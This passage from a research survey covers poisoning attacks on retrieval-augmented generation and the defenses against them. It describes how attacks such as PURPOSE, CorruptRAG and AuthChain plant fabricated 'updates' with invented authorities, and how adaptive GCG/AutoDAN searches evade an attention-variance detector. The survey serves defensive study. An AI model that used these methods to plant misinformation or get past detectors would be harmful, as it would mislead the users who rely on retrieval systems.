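RobustRAG lowered accuracy by 6 to 11 points on Natural Questions and by 16 to 21 on HotpotQA. If one passage names a film's director and another gives the director's birthplace, the model needs both to answer where the film's director was born. Given either passage alone, it responds "I don't know", and RobustRAG discards both passages. ReliabilityRAG drops such passages at the same step, so it should have the same problem, though Shen and colleagues did not test it on such questions. On MS-MARCO, however, RobustRAG raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 82% to 87%.

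The same mechanism helps the attacker. A poisoned passage states the false answer, so the model can answer from it alone even when the evidence for the correct answer is spread over several passages. One PoisonedRAG passage among ten succeeded against RobustRAG on 6% to 18% of the Natural Questions targets and 23% to 34% of the HotpotQA targets.

Larger groups let the model combine neighbouring passages. With groups of three, RobustRAG's token-probability version recovered the seven points it had lost on RealtimeQA with Mistral-7B. But certified accuracy fell, because ten passages make only four such groups and one poisoned passage then controls a quarter of the vote. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting a complex question into simple ones and voting on each.

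### How attackers respond

A certificate covers only a stated number of poisoned passages, so an attacker can get around a valid certificate by planting more. Jung and colleagues did this with CamoDocs, planting more passages than RobustRAG assumes, which explains the attack's success against that defense on HotpotQA. This is consistent with Xiang and colleagues' own calculation, in which RobustRAG's certified accuracy falls to zero when five of ten passages are poisoned.

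How easily an attacker can gain a majority depends on the collection. In *Through the Stealth Lens*, Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2026) consider it impractical in web search because of the cost of placing and maintaining many passages. In a document store that accepts outside contributions, an attacker can need as few as the ten documents that were enough in Pathak and Sharma's test.

The other response is to keep the poisoned passage in the minority but avoid having it flagged as contradicting the rest. Shen and colleagues observed that their inference model rarely flags an answer of the form "A or B" as contradicting "A". Their adaptive attack uses a poisoned passage that leads the model to such an answer, so the passage can join the consistent set and reach the final prompt. The attacker must then concede that the correct answer is possible, and the clean passages in the same prompt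 still support it. An attacker might concede less with a passage that makes the false answer look like a refinement of the correct one.

### The majority limit

Choudhary and colleagues state as an assumption that no defense can guarantee robustness against a poisoned majority without an external source of truth. The reasoning can be reconstructed with an example. Suppose a system retrieves the same ten passages in two situations, six supporting answer B and four supporting answer A. In the first, A is true and an attacker wrote the six. In the second, B is true and an attacker wrote the four. A rule that reads only the passages must give the same output in both, so it is wrong in one of them. If it always withstands four poisoned passages, it answers B in the second situation, and therefore also in the first. More generally, a rule that always withstands $k'$ poisoned passages out of $k$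 cannot always withstand $k - k'$.

The argument assumes that false passages can look exactly like honest ones. If poisoned text carries a trace that the attacker has not removed, a perplexity or clustering filter may tell the two apart. The argument also rules out only a guarantee of correct answers, so following the majority will still give the right answer most of the time where poisoned majorities are rare.

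A system could also withhold its answer whenever the vote is as close as six to four. It would then avoid the false answer in both situations, but an attacker who controls only four passages could block the correct answer, and one who controls all ten would still win the vote.

In practice, voting can fail even when an attacker controls fewer than half of the retrieved passages, because only passages that produce an answer count. If three of ten passages are malicious, three are honest and four are irrelevant, voting cannot distinguish the malicious three from the honest three. The attacker needs even fewer passages when honest sources disagree with one another.

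To escape the limit, a defense needs information that the attacker did not write. This can come from rank in a well-defended search engine, RADAR's record of earlier evidence, the model's parametric knowledge or a trusted reference. The defense then depends on whether the added source is reliable and hard to manipulate, rather than on how many passages agree.

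## Checks for conflict with known facts

A poisoned passage cannot change the model's parametric knowledge, so retrieved passages can be checked against it. For example, a passage might name a different head of a company than the one the model learned in training. Several systems check for such conflicts before answering, either between the passages and the model's knowledge or among the passages themselves. Researchers call this conflict resolution, and they call a system that does it a resolver.

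Researchers designed most resolvers to handle ordinary retrieval errors, not attacks. *Astute RAG* (2024), for example, aims to withstand poor retrieval results while keeping the benefit of good ones.

### How resolvers look for conflicts

Discern-and-Answer, from 2023, is an early form of the idea. Before the system answers, a discriminator, either a trained component or a prompted language model, judges which retrieved passages are false.

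*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) describes AstuteRAG as a three-stage procedure. First, the model writes passages from its own knowledge about the question, without seeing any documents. It then reads these together with the retrieved passages, each labelled by origin, identifies which ones agree and which conflict, and drops those that look irrelevant or unreliable. This second stage can run several times. Finally, the model drafts one answer from each group of passages and selects the most reliable, based on the passages' origin, the number of sources that confirm the answer, thoroughness and confidence. The defense therefore relies on a prompted language model to compare conflicting passages and does not reject them automatically.

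According to *DenialRAG*, TrustRAG's second stage removes passages that appear inconsistent with the model's parametric knowledge or with other retrieved evidence. A single poisoned passage forms no cluster, so most of the protection against it has to come from this check. On HotpotQA with GPT-4o-mini, five single-passage attacks succeeded 65% to 89% of the time without a defense and 60% to 82% with TrustRAG.

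FaithfulRAG gives more weight to the documents. The model lists relevant facts from memory, compares them with the retrieved text and reasons about any discrepancy, but the method is designed to produce an answer faithful to the text. With Mistral-7B, *FaithfulRAG* (2025) reports a score of 81.7% on FaithEval, a benchmark that tests whether a model follows the document it receives. The best earlier method scored 73.2%. Following the document is dangerous when an attacker wrote it, although it is desirable when the document is newer than the model.

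MADAM-RAG compares the passages with one another. It gives each passage to a separate copy of the model, called an agent, which answers from that passage alone. Over several rounds, the agents read each other's answers and can revise their own. Another model, the aggregator, then writes the final answer from this debate and may present more than one answer as correct.

The debate can expose a conflict without resolving it. In *Architecture Matters*, Korn (2026) rebuilt MADAM-RAG with GPT-5-mini and tested it on 921 questions from Natural Questions, with ten passages each. It appeared to detect contradictions more often than the three other designs tested, although the judge model that counted these detections was right only about half the time. Without an attack, MADAM-RAG gave no answer to 41.4% of the questions and answered 56.6% correctly, while the other designs answered about 92% correctly.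 Korn cautions that differences from the original implementation may account for some of this.

### The dilemma between updating and resisting

Operators add retrieval partly because facts change after a model's training ends. A passage reporting such a change contradicts what the model learned, just as a poisoned passage does. A resolver that always keeps the model's answer will withstand attacks on facts the model learned correctly, but it will also repeat every outdated fact. Always following the document instead would let the resolver pick up new facts but also accept poisoned ones.

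Suppose retrieved passages contradict the model on 100 questions, and the passages are right on 90 of them. Always keeping the model's answer would avoid ten false answers but lose 90 correct ones. If poisoned passages caused 90 of the conflicts instead, the same rule would work well. The best rule depends on how common attacks are, which the operator does not know and the attacker can change.

A defense that resists retrieved text too strongly can lose much of the benefit of retrieval. TrustRAG lost nearly all of that benefit on NeoQA's invented news events, although its clustering stage may have caused much of the loss.

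A resolver has to judge whether a conflict reflects an update or an error. One clue is whether the passage explains why older sources differ, but an attacker can write such an explanation too.

### False answers presented as corrections

CorruptRAG uses a single passage that describes the correct answer as outdated and the false one as the latest finding. In one version, a language model rewrites the claim as encyclopedia-style prose. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* reports that this version succeeded 85% to 97% of the time across four GPT models and the three usual benchmarks, compared with 52% to 83% for a single PoisonedRAG passage. Adding correct passages to the context had less effect on CorruptRAG, whose text already explains why other sources would disagree. Its success rate on Natural Questions fell from 95% to 81%, while PoisonedRAG's fell from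 69% to 14%.

AuthChain, the attack in *One Shot Dominance* (2025), tries to make one passage more credible than both the model's memory and the other documents. The passage covers every element of the question in a self-contained chain of evidence, then adds a recent date and an invented endorsement from a suitable institution. Averaged over six models, the attack succeeded on 87.0% of targets from HotpotQA, 81.5% from MS-MARCO and 77.8% from Natural Questions.

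The attack in *DenialRAG* names the correct answer, claims that earlier sources reported it by mistake, and gives a reason for the mistake. It succeeded 86% to 94% of the time against Mistral-7B. Removing this denial lowered the average success rate across four models by 17 points.

A flat denial works less well on more capable models. DenialRAG's average success rate fell from 83.5% on four cheaper models to 53.2% on four more capable ones, while CorruptRAG's fell only from 76.5% to 64.7%. *DenialRAG* offers a plausible explanation, which is that a model can check a denial against what it knows but cannot tell from memory whether a fact has changed since training.

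ToxicRAG adds a cause for the change. Its passage acknowledges the old answer, describes invented events that supposedly overturned it, and attributes the new answer to several institutions. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) report success rates of 61% to 91% across twelve combinations of dataset and model, 0 to 11 percentage points above the best earlier attack. This evidence is preliminary because they ran each test once on small models, tested no defenses, and used a Natural Questions collection with fewer than 130 clean passages instead of the usual 2.7 million.

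### PURPOSE: an invented event that fits the facts

*PURPOSE* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack designed specifically for resolvers. The attacker knows the question and its correct answer but cannot see the retriever, the answering model or the other passages. To estimate what the resolver will treat as established, the attacker asks a public language model for facts related to the question, because well-known facts are likely to appear both in another model's memory and in the clean passages.

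Let $F_q$ be these facts, $a$ the true answer and $a^*$ the attacker's answer. The attacker invents an event $e$ that should meet three conditions:

$$F_q \cup \{e\} \not\models \bot, \qquad F_q \cup \{e\} \models a^*, \qquad e \models \neg a$$

The first condition is that the event does not contradict the known facts. The second is that the facts and the event together imply the false answer. The third is that the event alone rules out the true answer.

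Wang and colleagues give the example question "Who is the CEO of Apple?" A passage that simply gives another name contradicts well-documented facts about Tim Cook. They instead invent a recent handover in which Cook steps down and the attacker's candidate succeeds him. This story is consistent with the model's stored facts about Cook's time as chief executive, and together they imply the false answer.

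A genuine report of a new chief executive would meet the same three conditions, as would any real update that is new to the model. A check for logical contradictions therefore cannot distinguish the true report from the false one.

The finished passage places the event in a narrative and cites authoritative-sounding sources. It opens by restating the question and gives the false answer near the beginning and at the end.

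PURPOSE's passages reduce conflict with known facts but do not eliminate it. A judge model rated how far each passage clashed with those facts, from 0 for no conflict to 3 for direct contradiction, with 1 for a coherent update. PURPOSE averaged between 1.1 and 1.3 on the three datasets, and PoisonedRAG between 2.6 and 2.9. For questions about facts that do not normally change, the event described in the passage has to revise the record itself.

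### Results against three resolvers

Wang and colleagues tested PURPOSE in 45 settings, which combined the three usual benchmarks, five answering models and three resolvers. They used 100 questions from each benchmark and planted one passage per question, and the system retrieved five passages. They compared PURPOSE with PoisonedRAG, AuthChain and PARADOX, which analyses the documents the target system retrieves and writes a passage to match. PURPOSE had the highest attack success rate in 35 settings, and its average was 9.7 points higher than that of PARADOX, the strongest earlier attack.

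The table averages the attack success rates over the five models and three datasets. A response that presents both the true and the false answer as possible counts as a successful attack. The last column gives accuracy without an attack.

| Resolver | PoisonedRAG | AuthChain | PARADOX | PURPOSE | Accuracy, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 49% | 71% | 76% | 77% |
| AstuteRAG | 9% | 12% | 24% | 38% | 89% |
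| FaithfulRAG | 49% | 50% | 72% | 79% | 74% |
| MADAM-RAG | 17% | 16% | 25% | 33% | 59% |

AstuteRAG cut PoisonedRAG's success rate by more than four fifths, but PURPOSE's by only half. FaithfulRAG offered no protection on average against any of the four attacks, which is consistent with its aim of following the document. PURPOSE had its lowest success rate against MADAM-RAG, but that defense considerably reduced accuracy on clean questions. MADAM-RAG also often hedged by giving both the correct answer and the attacker's. With DeepSeek-V3.2 on Natural Questions, the attack succeeded 64% of the time, and hedged answers accounted for 25 of those 64 percentage points.

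AstuteRAG's high clean accuracy was measured on older benchmarks. The models can answer many of the questions without retrieval, which gives an advantage to a system that also uses what the model learned in training. Doing so could lower accuracy on facts that have changed since training, but these benchmarks would not show that.

PURPOSE's advantage came from what happened after retrieval. The retriever returned PURPOSE's passage for 83% of the Natural Questions targets, compared with 99% for PoisonedRAG.

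A step-by-step test with DeepSeek-V3.2 on Natural Questions gives some idea of which elements of the attack mattered. Against AstuteRAG, a passage that only asserted the false answer succeeded 19% of the time. Adding an invented event raised this to 34%, and making the event fit the known facts left it at 34%. Restructuring the passage around the question and citing unnamed authorities raised it to 54%, and naming the authorities raised it to 61%. Against MADAM-RAG, making the event fit the known facts raised the success rate from 52% to 64%. The logical conditions therefore explain only part of PURPOSE's success, and against AstuteRAG the presentation of the claim seems to matter more.

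The question of who won the most NBA most-valuable-player awards illustrates how each resolver can fail. The correct answer is Kareem Abdul-Jabbar, with six. The poisoned passage describes an invented 2024 review that transferred one of his awards to Michael Jordan.

With AstuteRAG, the model first wrote from memory, with high confidence, that Abdul-Jabbar had six awards, but then accepted the review as newer information and answered Jordan. With FaithfulRAG, the model had the correct counts of six awards for Abdul-Jabbar and five for Jordan, but it treated the transfer as a correction and reported no conflict. In MADAM-RAG's first round, the aggregator wrote that accepted NBA history did not support the claim. Four agents came to agree on Abdul-Jabbar, one kept answering Jordan, and the aggregator eventually gave both names.

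Wang and colleagues consider the invented review logically consistent with the model's knowledge. That is doubtful, because Abdul-Jabbar cannot still have six awards after losing one. The example suggests that a resolver may accept even a real contradiction if the passage presents it as an official revision.

### Why the answering model matters

AstuteRAG's average hides large differences between models. The table shows its results on Natural Questions, alongside PURPOSE's success rate without a resolver.

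| Answering model | PURPOSE, no resolver | PoisonedRAG, AstuteRAG | PURPOSE, AstuteRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82% | 8% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82% | 11% | 61% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 76% | 5% | 32% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 60% | 3% | 19% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69% | 9% | 11% |

Switching the attack on AstuteRAG from PoisonedRAG to PURPOSE raised the success rate by 50 points with DeepSeek-V3.2 but by only two with GPT-5.2. A static test with PoisonedRAG would have made the defense look about equally strong with all five models.

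Differences in knowledge are an unlikely explanation, because without an attack AstuteRAG answered 89% or 90% of these questions correctly with every model. The models seem to differ more in how they respond to a passage claiming that their knowledge is out of date.

PURPOSE succeeded 69% of the time against GPT-5.2 without a resolver and 76% with FaithfulRAG, so the model does not simply ignore documents. The rate was much lower with the two resolvers that make it compare competing answers, at 11% with AstuteRAG and 21% with MADAM-RAG. However, with MADAM-RAG it answered only 36% of the questions correctly even without an attack. GPT-5.2 may be better at such comparisons. It may also have been trained on more recent text, which could make it less likely to accept a supposedly major event that the text never mentions. Neither explanation has direct experimental support.

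The model that writes the attack could also affect its success. DeepSeek-V3.2 supplied the known facts and wrote the poisoned passages, which may therefore have suited its own memory particularly well, although they worked even better on Llama-3.3-70B. When Wang and colleagues used other models to write the passages for Natural Questions, the success rate against AstuteRAG ranged from 25% with Llama to 56% with GPT-5.2. They did not report having GPT-5.2 both supply the facts and answer the questions, which would be a stronger test of its resistance.

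Other attacks did better than PURPOSE against GPT-5.2. On HotpotQA with AstuteRAG, PARADOX succeeded 41% of the time and PURPOSE 23%. Wang and colleagues also tested CorruptRAG, separately from the comparison of 45 settings. Its success rate with AstuteRAG averaged 26% across four models, compared with 42% for PURPOSE. With GPT-5.2, though, it beat PURPOSE on all three datasets and reached 49% on HotpotQA.

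*DenialRAG* found a similar spread between models. The paper's own attack succeeded against AstuteRAG 8% of the time on GPT-5.2 and 75% to 86% of the time on Mistral-7B. The rate on GPT-5-mini was 60% to 68%, higher than on the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, so newer or larger models are not necessarily safer. For CorruptRAG on HotpotQA with GPT-5.2, *DenialRAG* measured a success rate of only 7%, far below the 49% from the other experiment. Success rates evidently depend a good deal on how researchers reimplement the attack and the defense.

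Even if the 11% figure were reliable, it would show only that GPT-5.2 resists false updates under AstuteRAG. To find out whether the model avoids the dilemma, researchers would also have to measure how many true updates it accepts when they contradict its memory, because a model that rejected every contradicting update would also do very well on the false ones.

### Checking the update itself

Wang and colleagues suggest checking whether a claimed update is traceable, verifiable and valid at the time in question. They do not test this, but the attacks give some indication of what such checks would need.

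A date inside a passage is weak evidence because the attacker writes it. AuthChain, for example, adds recent dates. The date the operator records when a document arrives is harder to fake, and it could expose a passage that arrived yesterday but reports a famous event from two years ago. Such a mismatch would only justify closer inspection, since operators also add old documents late. An attacker could avoid it by inventing a more recent event.

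A date check could also distinguish facts that change, such as who holds an office, from facts that don't, such as who played a role in a 1995 film. Wang and colleagues classed 43 of their 100 Natural Questions as having fixed answers. PURPOSE succeeded against AstuteRAG on 40% of these, compared with 34% of the questions about changeable facts, so the resolver was no better at resisting attacks on fixed facts. Requiring much stronger evidence before revising a fixed fact could block many of these attacks with little effect on ordinary news. It would also delay genuine corrections, such as a new finding about a historical date.

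A passage can cite a real institution for an announcement it never made, so recognizing the institution's name is not enough. The system would have to find the announcement through a channel that the attacker does not control. Penalizing suspicious citations alone would achieve less, because PURPOSE still succeeded 54% of the time in the step-by-step test against AstuteRAG when it did not name its authorities.

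The system could also look for other reports of the event. A real change of chief executive at Apple would produce many independent reports, while an invented one may appear only in a single planted passage. The system must search for the change itself rather than the old answer, because passages that name Tim Cook could have been written before a handover. An attacker could plant several reports, but that takes more documents, which a clustering filter could detect.

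Korn's experiment indirectly supports reading more widely. With one CorruptRAG passage per question, a standard system that read ten passages gave the attacker's answer on 81.9% of the questions it had answered correctly before the attack. A recursive language model, which uses code to search and compare a much larger body of text on the topic, did so on 24.4%. Both used GPT-5-mini and had similar accuracy without an attack. But the attacker did not adapt the passage to either design, and the experiment did not include genuine updates.

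Requiring a second report works best for public events. A change to a company's refund policy may appear in only one internal document, and a system that waits for confirmation would keep giving customers the old policy.

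## Signals from inside the retriever and the language model

A single fluent passage that reports a plausible update can pass a perplexity filter, a clustering filter and a check against known facts. To succeed, it must still change the model's answer while clean passages in the same prompt support a different one. Several defenses look for signs of this inside the model, on the reasoning that such a passage must influence the answer more than the clean ones do. Others examine the retriever, where the attacker's effort to raise a document's rank may also leave signs.

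### Attention as a measure of influence

When a language model generates a token, it gives every earlier token an attention weight, which controls how much that earlier token contributes to the computation. Choudhary and colleagues' Attention-Variance Filter uses these weights to estimate how much each passage influenced the answer.

The model first answers from all $k$ retrieved passages. The filter then averages the attention weights over the model's layers and attention heads (parallel units that each compute their own weights). This gives one number, $A_{ij}$, for the attention from the $i$-th token of the answer to the $j$-th token of the prompt. For an answer of $l$ tokens, passage $p$ gets the score

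$$\text{Score}_\alpha(p) = \sum_{i=1}^{l} \; \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{Top}_\alpha(p)} A_{ij}$$

where $\text{Top}_\alpha(p)$ contains the $\alpha$ tokens of the passage that receive the most attention. Counting only these tokens keeps long passages from scoring high merely because of their length. Choudhary and colleagues tried 5, 10 and all tokens. The normalized passage attention score is the passage's percentage of the total:

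$$\text{NPAS}_\alpha(p) = 100 \cdot \frac{\text{Score}_\alpha(p)}{\sum_{t=1}^{k} \text{Score}_\alpha(p_t)}$$

Across two models and three datasets, the most-attended token in a successful poisoned passage received on average 2.6 to 6 times as much attention as the most-attended token in a clean one. For example, one test question was how many of the six planned central towers of Barcelona's Sagrada Família are complete. The correct answer was five, but the answer in the poisoned passage was three. With Llama 2, tokens such as "3" and "6" in that passage received more attention than many of the clean passages did in total.

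### The removal loop and its threshold

Models tend to pay slightly more attention to text near the end of the prompt, so the filter sorts the passages by score. It then computes the scores again and takes their variance. If the variance is at most a threshold $\delta$, the filter stops. Otherwise it removes the highest-scoring passage and repeats the calculation, until it has removed a fraction $\epsilon$ of the passages. The operator sets $\epsilon$ to the largest fraction they expect to be poisoned. In the main tests, $\epsilon$ was 0.1 and the system retrieved ten passages, so the filter could remove only one, the same number the attacker had planted.

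Choudhary and colleagues set $\delta$ to 26.2 for every model and dataset. This value is the mean plus one standard deviation of the variance they measured with Llama 2 on clean passages for RealtimeQA.

A short calculation shows how much attention this threshold allows an attacker. Ten passages with equal attention score 10 each. If $m$ poisoned passages score $10 + d$ each and the clean ones share the rest equally, the variance is

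$$\sigma^2 = \frac{m\,d^2}{10 - m}$$

Setting this to 26.2 gives the most attention that the poisoned passages can receive before the filter removes anything.

| Poisoned passages among ten | Highest score for each | Combined share of attention |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 20% | 40% |
| 3 | 18% | 53% |
| 4 | 16% | 65% |

A single poisoned passage can draw three times as much attention as each clean one without exceeding the permitted variance, and three poisoned passages can draw more than half of the total attention. In practice, the attacker's passages must draw less than this, because attention also varies among clean passages, which uses up some of the permitted variance.

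### A game for measuring stealth

Choudhary and colleagues define stealth through a game. An arbiter picks a question and retrieves a clean set of passages. The attacker adds poisoned passages to the collection, and the arbiter retrieves a second set. The defender receives both sets in random order and has to say which one is poisoned. The defender's advantage is

$$\text{Adv} = \big|\Pr[\text{defender wins}] - \tfrac{1}{2}\big|$$

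An attack is $\tau$-stealthy if no defender with realistic computing power has an advantage above $\tau$. If $\tau$ is zero, no such defender does better than random guessing. Experiments can only disprove stealth, by finding a defender whose advantage exceeds $\tau$, because the definition also covers defenders that nobody has invented yet.

Their own defender chooses the set with the higher attention variance. Against attacks that had succeeded on the undefended system, it won 78% of the time on average, ranging from 41% to 99% depending on the model, dataset, attack and $\alpha$. Like AUROC, this figure does not depend on a threshold. The game is also easier than the task of a deployed filter, which receives only one set and has no clean version to compare it with.

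### Results against static attacks

The main tests used 100 questions per dataset, with one poisoned passage placed directly among ten retrieved ones. The table shows results on RealtimeQA when the filter counts all tokens. Each cell gives the figure without the filter, then with it. The prompt injection is a passage that instructs the model to give the attacker's answer.

| Model | PoisonedRAG, ASR | Prompt injection, ASR | Accuracy, no attack |
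|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 23% → 9% | 27% → 2% | 72% → 64% |
| Llama 2 | 17% → 7% | 88% → 5% | 61% → 56% |
| Llama 3.1 | 29% → 6% | 14% → 3% | 71% → 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled | 17% → 9% | 50% → 10% | 56% → 57% |
| GPT-4o | 27% → 9% | 33% → 7% | 70% → 63% |

GPT-4o does not expose its attention weights, so the filter used Mistral-7B's weights on the same passages. It worked about as well with GPT-4o as it did elsewhere, which suggests that different models attend to similar parts of a poisoned passage. An attacker may therefore also be able to tune passages on an open model when the target is closed.

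RobustRAG's keyword version had a slightly lower average attack success rate across 30 settings (4.0% compared with 5.8%). But its accuracy under attack was lower in 17 of them because it discards most of the text.

The number of tokens that the filter counts can greatly affect how often an attack succeeds. With Llama 2 and passages from Wikipedia, the prompt injection succeeded on 46% of the Natural Questions targets when the filter counted all tokens, but on only 6% when it counted five. On a multiple-choice form of RealtimeQA, however, CorruptRAG succeeded less often when the filter counted all tokens (19%) than when it counted five (40%). An operator has to choose a setting without knowing which attack an adversary will use.

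At the default threshold, the filter also removed a passage in 9% to 36% of the clean sets that Choudhary and colleagues checked. Losing one of ten clean passages is often harmless, but when the filter counted five tokens, Mistral-7B's accuracy on Natural Questions with Wikipedia passages fell from 59% to 43%.

### The adaptive attack

Choudhary and colleagues also attacked their own filter. They assumed an attacker with access to the model, the question and the exact clean passages that the system would retrieve. Starting from a PoisonedRAG passage, the attacker edits the text to minimize

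$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}} + \lambda \cdot \text{Var}(\text{NPAS})$$

The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}}$ falls as the model gives more probability to the false answer, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the attention variance. Deleting the words that state the false answer would lower the variance but weaken the attack, so the attack searches for replacements that keep both terms low. The experiments used $\lambda = 0.1$, the best of three values in a trial on RealtimeQA, and ran up to 100 steps with each of two search methods from jailbreak research. GCG uses gradients to swap tokens, and AutoDAN evolves whole texts with a genetic algorithm.

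| Attack success rate with the filter | RealtimeQA, multiple choice | RealtimeQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, GCG | 15% | 30% | 10% |
| Llama 2, AutoDAN | 35% | 20% | 10% |
| Mistral-7B, GCG | 25% | 25% | 35% |
| Mistral-7B, AutoDAN | 20% | 15% | 25% |

The average success rate is 22%. Each cell is based on 20 questions, so one question changes it by five points. The highest figure, 35%, means seven successes, with a 95% confidence interval from about 18% to 57%. The table therefore can't show which dataset is safer or which search method is stronger. Its results also aren't directly comparable with the static ones, because Choudhary and colleagues favoured questions on which earlier attacks had succeeded.

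The test is large enough to show that an attacker can get past the filter, but it gives little evidence of how often a better attack would succeed. The search ended as soon as the variance fell below the threshold, even if the edits had weakened the false claim. An attacker could instead keep searching until the passage both passed the filter and produced the false answer. Choudhary and colleagues also tried only three weights and gave the attacker a single passage, although the calculation above suggests that using two or three would make it much easier to stay below the threshold. Even the static PoisonedRAG attack succeeded 33% of the time, averaged over models, when four of ten passages were poisoned.

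The search took an average of 6,200 to 18,600 seconds per question, or up to about five hours. Choudhary and colleagues conclude that the attack is an extreme case and impractical at scale. That is a fair objection to an attack on thousands of questions, but someone who wants to change the answer to one valuable question can easily run one processor for five hours.

The access requirement is a more serious obstacle because an outsider rarely knows exactly which clean passages will appear beside the poisoned one. A RAG attacker could average over many plausible sets of these passages, much as attackers on image classifiers averaged over randomized inputs. The paper reports no test of this approach and leaves attacks without full access as an open problem.

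### Must an effective attack be visible?

Choudhary and colleagues argue that the trade-off between stealth and effectiveness is fundamental, because a few passages that override many must have an unusual influence on the answer, which is in principle detectable. They expect this to hold when the poisoned passages are a minority, the clean ones agree on the correct answer, at least two clean passages support it, and the attack aims at a specific false answer.

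The requirement for redundant evidence is the most likely to fail in ordinary use. Suppose one clean passage answers the question and the other nine are irrelevant. The useful passage might draw 46% of the attention and the others 6% each, which gives a variance of 144. If a poisoned passage replaces one of the irrelevant ones and splits the attention evenly with the useful one, each draws 26% and the variance falls to 64. A defender who assumes the set with the higher variance is poisoned would then flag the clean set. The filter would also score the two passages as equally suspicious and could easily delete the useful one.

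Questions like this might explain why the defender sometimes did worse than a coin toss on Natural Questions, though the experiment did not test this. They are probably common, since most of the search results that Shen and colleagues examined did not contain the correct answer word for word. An attacker can also find them by choosing subjects with little written about them.

The condition about a specific false answer excludes attacks such as DEJA, which make the system give fluent but evasive answers. These attacks don't need a false name or number to appear in the output, so attention may be less likely to concentrate on a few tokens. Choudhary and colleagues did not test this kind of attack and limit their claim accordingly.

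The attention a passage receives can differ from its influence on the answer. Choudhary and colleagues do not claim that attention measures what caused an answer, and their adaptive attack shows that an attacker can reduce the attention trace while keeping the false answer. The malicious passage may still influence the answer. A defender could measure influence more directly by removing each passage in turn and checking whether the answer changes, but this requires one extra model run per passage. It would also flag a legitimate passage that is the only one to contain the answer.

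The argument is therefore convincing when several clean passages give the same answer, but much weaker when only one does. Even when a trace must exist, Choudhary and colleagues do not settle whether a defender can always find it with a realistic amount of computation.

### Keeping passages from reading one another

In an ordinary language model, each token can attend to every token before it, so earlier passages in the prompt can influence how the model processes later ones. *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2026) introduces SDAG, which prevents this by changing the attention mask, the table that determines which tokens can attend to which. A token in a retrieved passage can attend only to the instructions and to earlier tokens in the same passage. Tokens in the question and answer, which come after the passages,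 can still attend to all of them.

With SDAG, the model processes each passage separately, as it does with RobustRAG, but it can still combine facts from several passages when it writes the answer. SDAG does not score passages for suspicion or remove any.

The table gives attack success rates for Llama-8B with the E5 retriever and PoisonedRAG passages, using 1,000 questions per dataset.

| Poisoned / retrieved | Attention | HotpotQA | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
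|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 5 | Ordinary | 68% | 47% | 41% |
| 1 / 5 | SDAG | 41% | 20% | 17% |
| 1 / 10 | Ordinary | 66% | 41% | 36% |
| 1 / 10 | SDAG | 28% | 11% | 10% |
| 3 / 10 | Ordinary | 82% | 66% | 55% |
| 3 / 10 | SDAG | 67% | 49% | 43% |

SDAG helps most against a single poisoned passage, where clustering filters are weak. With one poisoned passage among five, the clustering filter RAGDefender left the attack success rate at 70% on HotpotQA, slightly above the undefended rate. SDAG's protection is modest against three poisoned passages among ten.

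Dekel and colleagues attribute the benefit to less contamination of the clean passages. In one experiment, they measured how likely the model was to begin the correct answer from its internal representation of a single clean passage. The probability was 4.9% with ordinary attention and 6.0% with SDAG, a small but statistically significant difference.

SDAG's benefit cannot come only from its mask stopping the poisoned passage from influencing the clean ones. In the main single-passage tests, the poisoned passage came last, and a token can't attend to text that follows it, so the poisoned passage could not have influenced the clean ones even without the mask. When Dekel and colleagues moved it to the start, where it could influence all the others without the mask, SDAG's benefit was about the same. The mask also stops the poisoned passage from drawing on the clean ones, which may matter just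 as much.

SDAG lowered accuracy by three to seven points on clean HotpotQA questions when the prompt contained only the relevant documents. Briefly training the models with the new mask more than recovered the loss, but the ordinary models in the comparison received no such training.

Dekel and colleagues tested two attackers they call adaptive. One sees the clean passages and writes a poisoned passage that overlaps with them, and the other sees SDAG's answer and revises the passage to contradict it. With five passages on Natural Questions, they succeeded about 18% and 17% of the time, almost no better than the static attack's 17%. A simpler attacker, which chose whichever of five finished passages had an embedding closest to the clean ones, succeeded 23% of the time.

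None of these attackers optimized a passage with the mask in place. An attacker with access to the model could do so, and the mask would make part of the work easier. It stops the poisoned passage from attending to the other passages, so the poisoned passage's internal representation depends only on its own text, the instructions and its position. The attacker can therefore compute that representation without knowing which clean passages the system will retrieve.

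RevPRAG distinguishes poisoned answers from ordinary ones using the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it answers. It can flag an answer, but another method has to find the passage responsible. An attacker with the model and a substitute detector could add that detector's score to the attack's objective in place of the attention variance. Carlini and Wagner attacked image detectors in a similar way.

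### Traces in the retriever

*RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, 2025) proposes two defenses that act before the language model receives any input. The paper assumes that the attacker starts with a document that would not normally rank for the question and adds text to make it rank. Both defenses are meant to cancel the effect of that added text.

RAGPart cuts each document into $N$ fragments and embeds them separately. It averages the embeddings of every combination of $k$ fragments, runs a search with each set of averages, and keeps the documents that appear most often in the results. With $N = 5$ and $k = 3$ there are ten combinations. If the added text is in one fragment, averaging reduces its effect on the embedding.

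RAGMask retrieves more documents than it needs and hides short stretches of each one in turn. If hiding a stretch lowers the document's similarity to the question by at least a set amount, RAGMask deletes that stretch. It then ranks the documents again.

The table shows results on Natural Questions with the Contriever retriever. An attack counts as successful if the retriever returns at least one poisoned document, regardless of what the model would answer. The AdvRAGgen attack trains a language model to paraphrase a document so that it ranks highly for the question without copying the question's wording.

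| | No defense | RAGPart | RAGMask |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip, attack success | 87% | 0% | 7% |
| Question added to the document, attack success | 78% | 3% | 4% |
| AdvRAGgen, attack success | 91% | 6% | 8% |
| At least one relevant document found, no attack | 78% | 54% | 69% |

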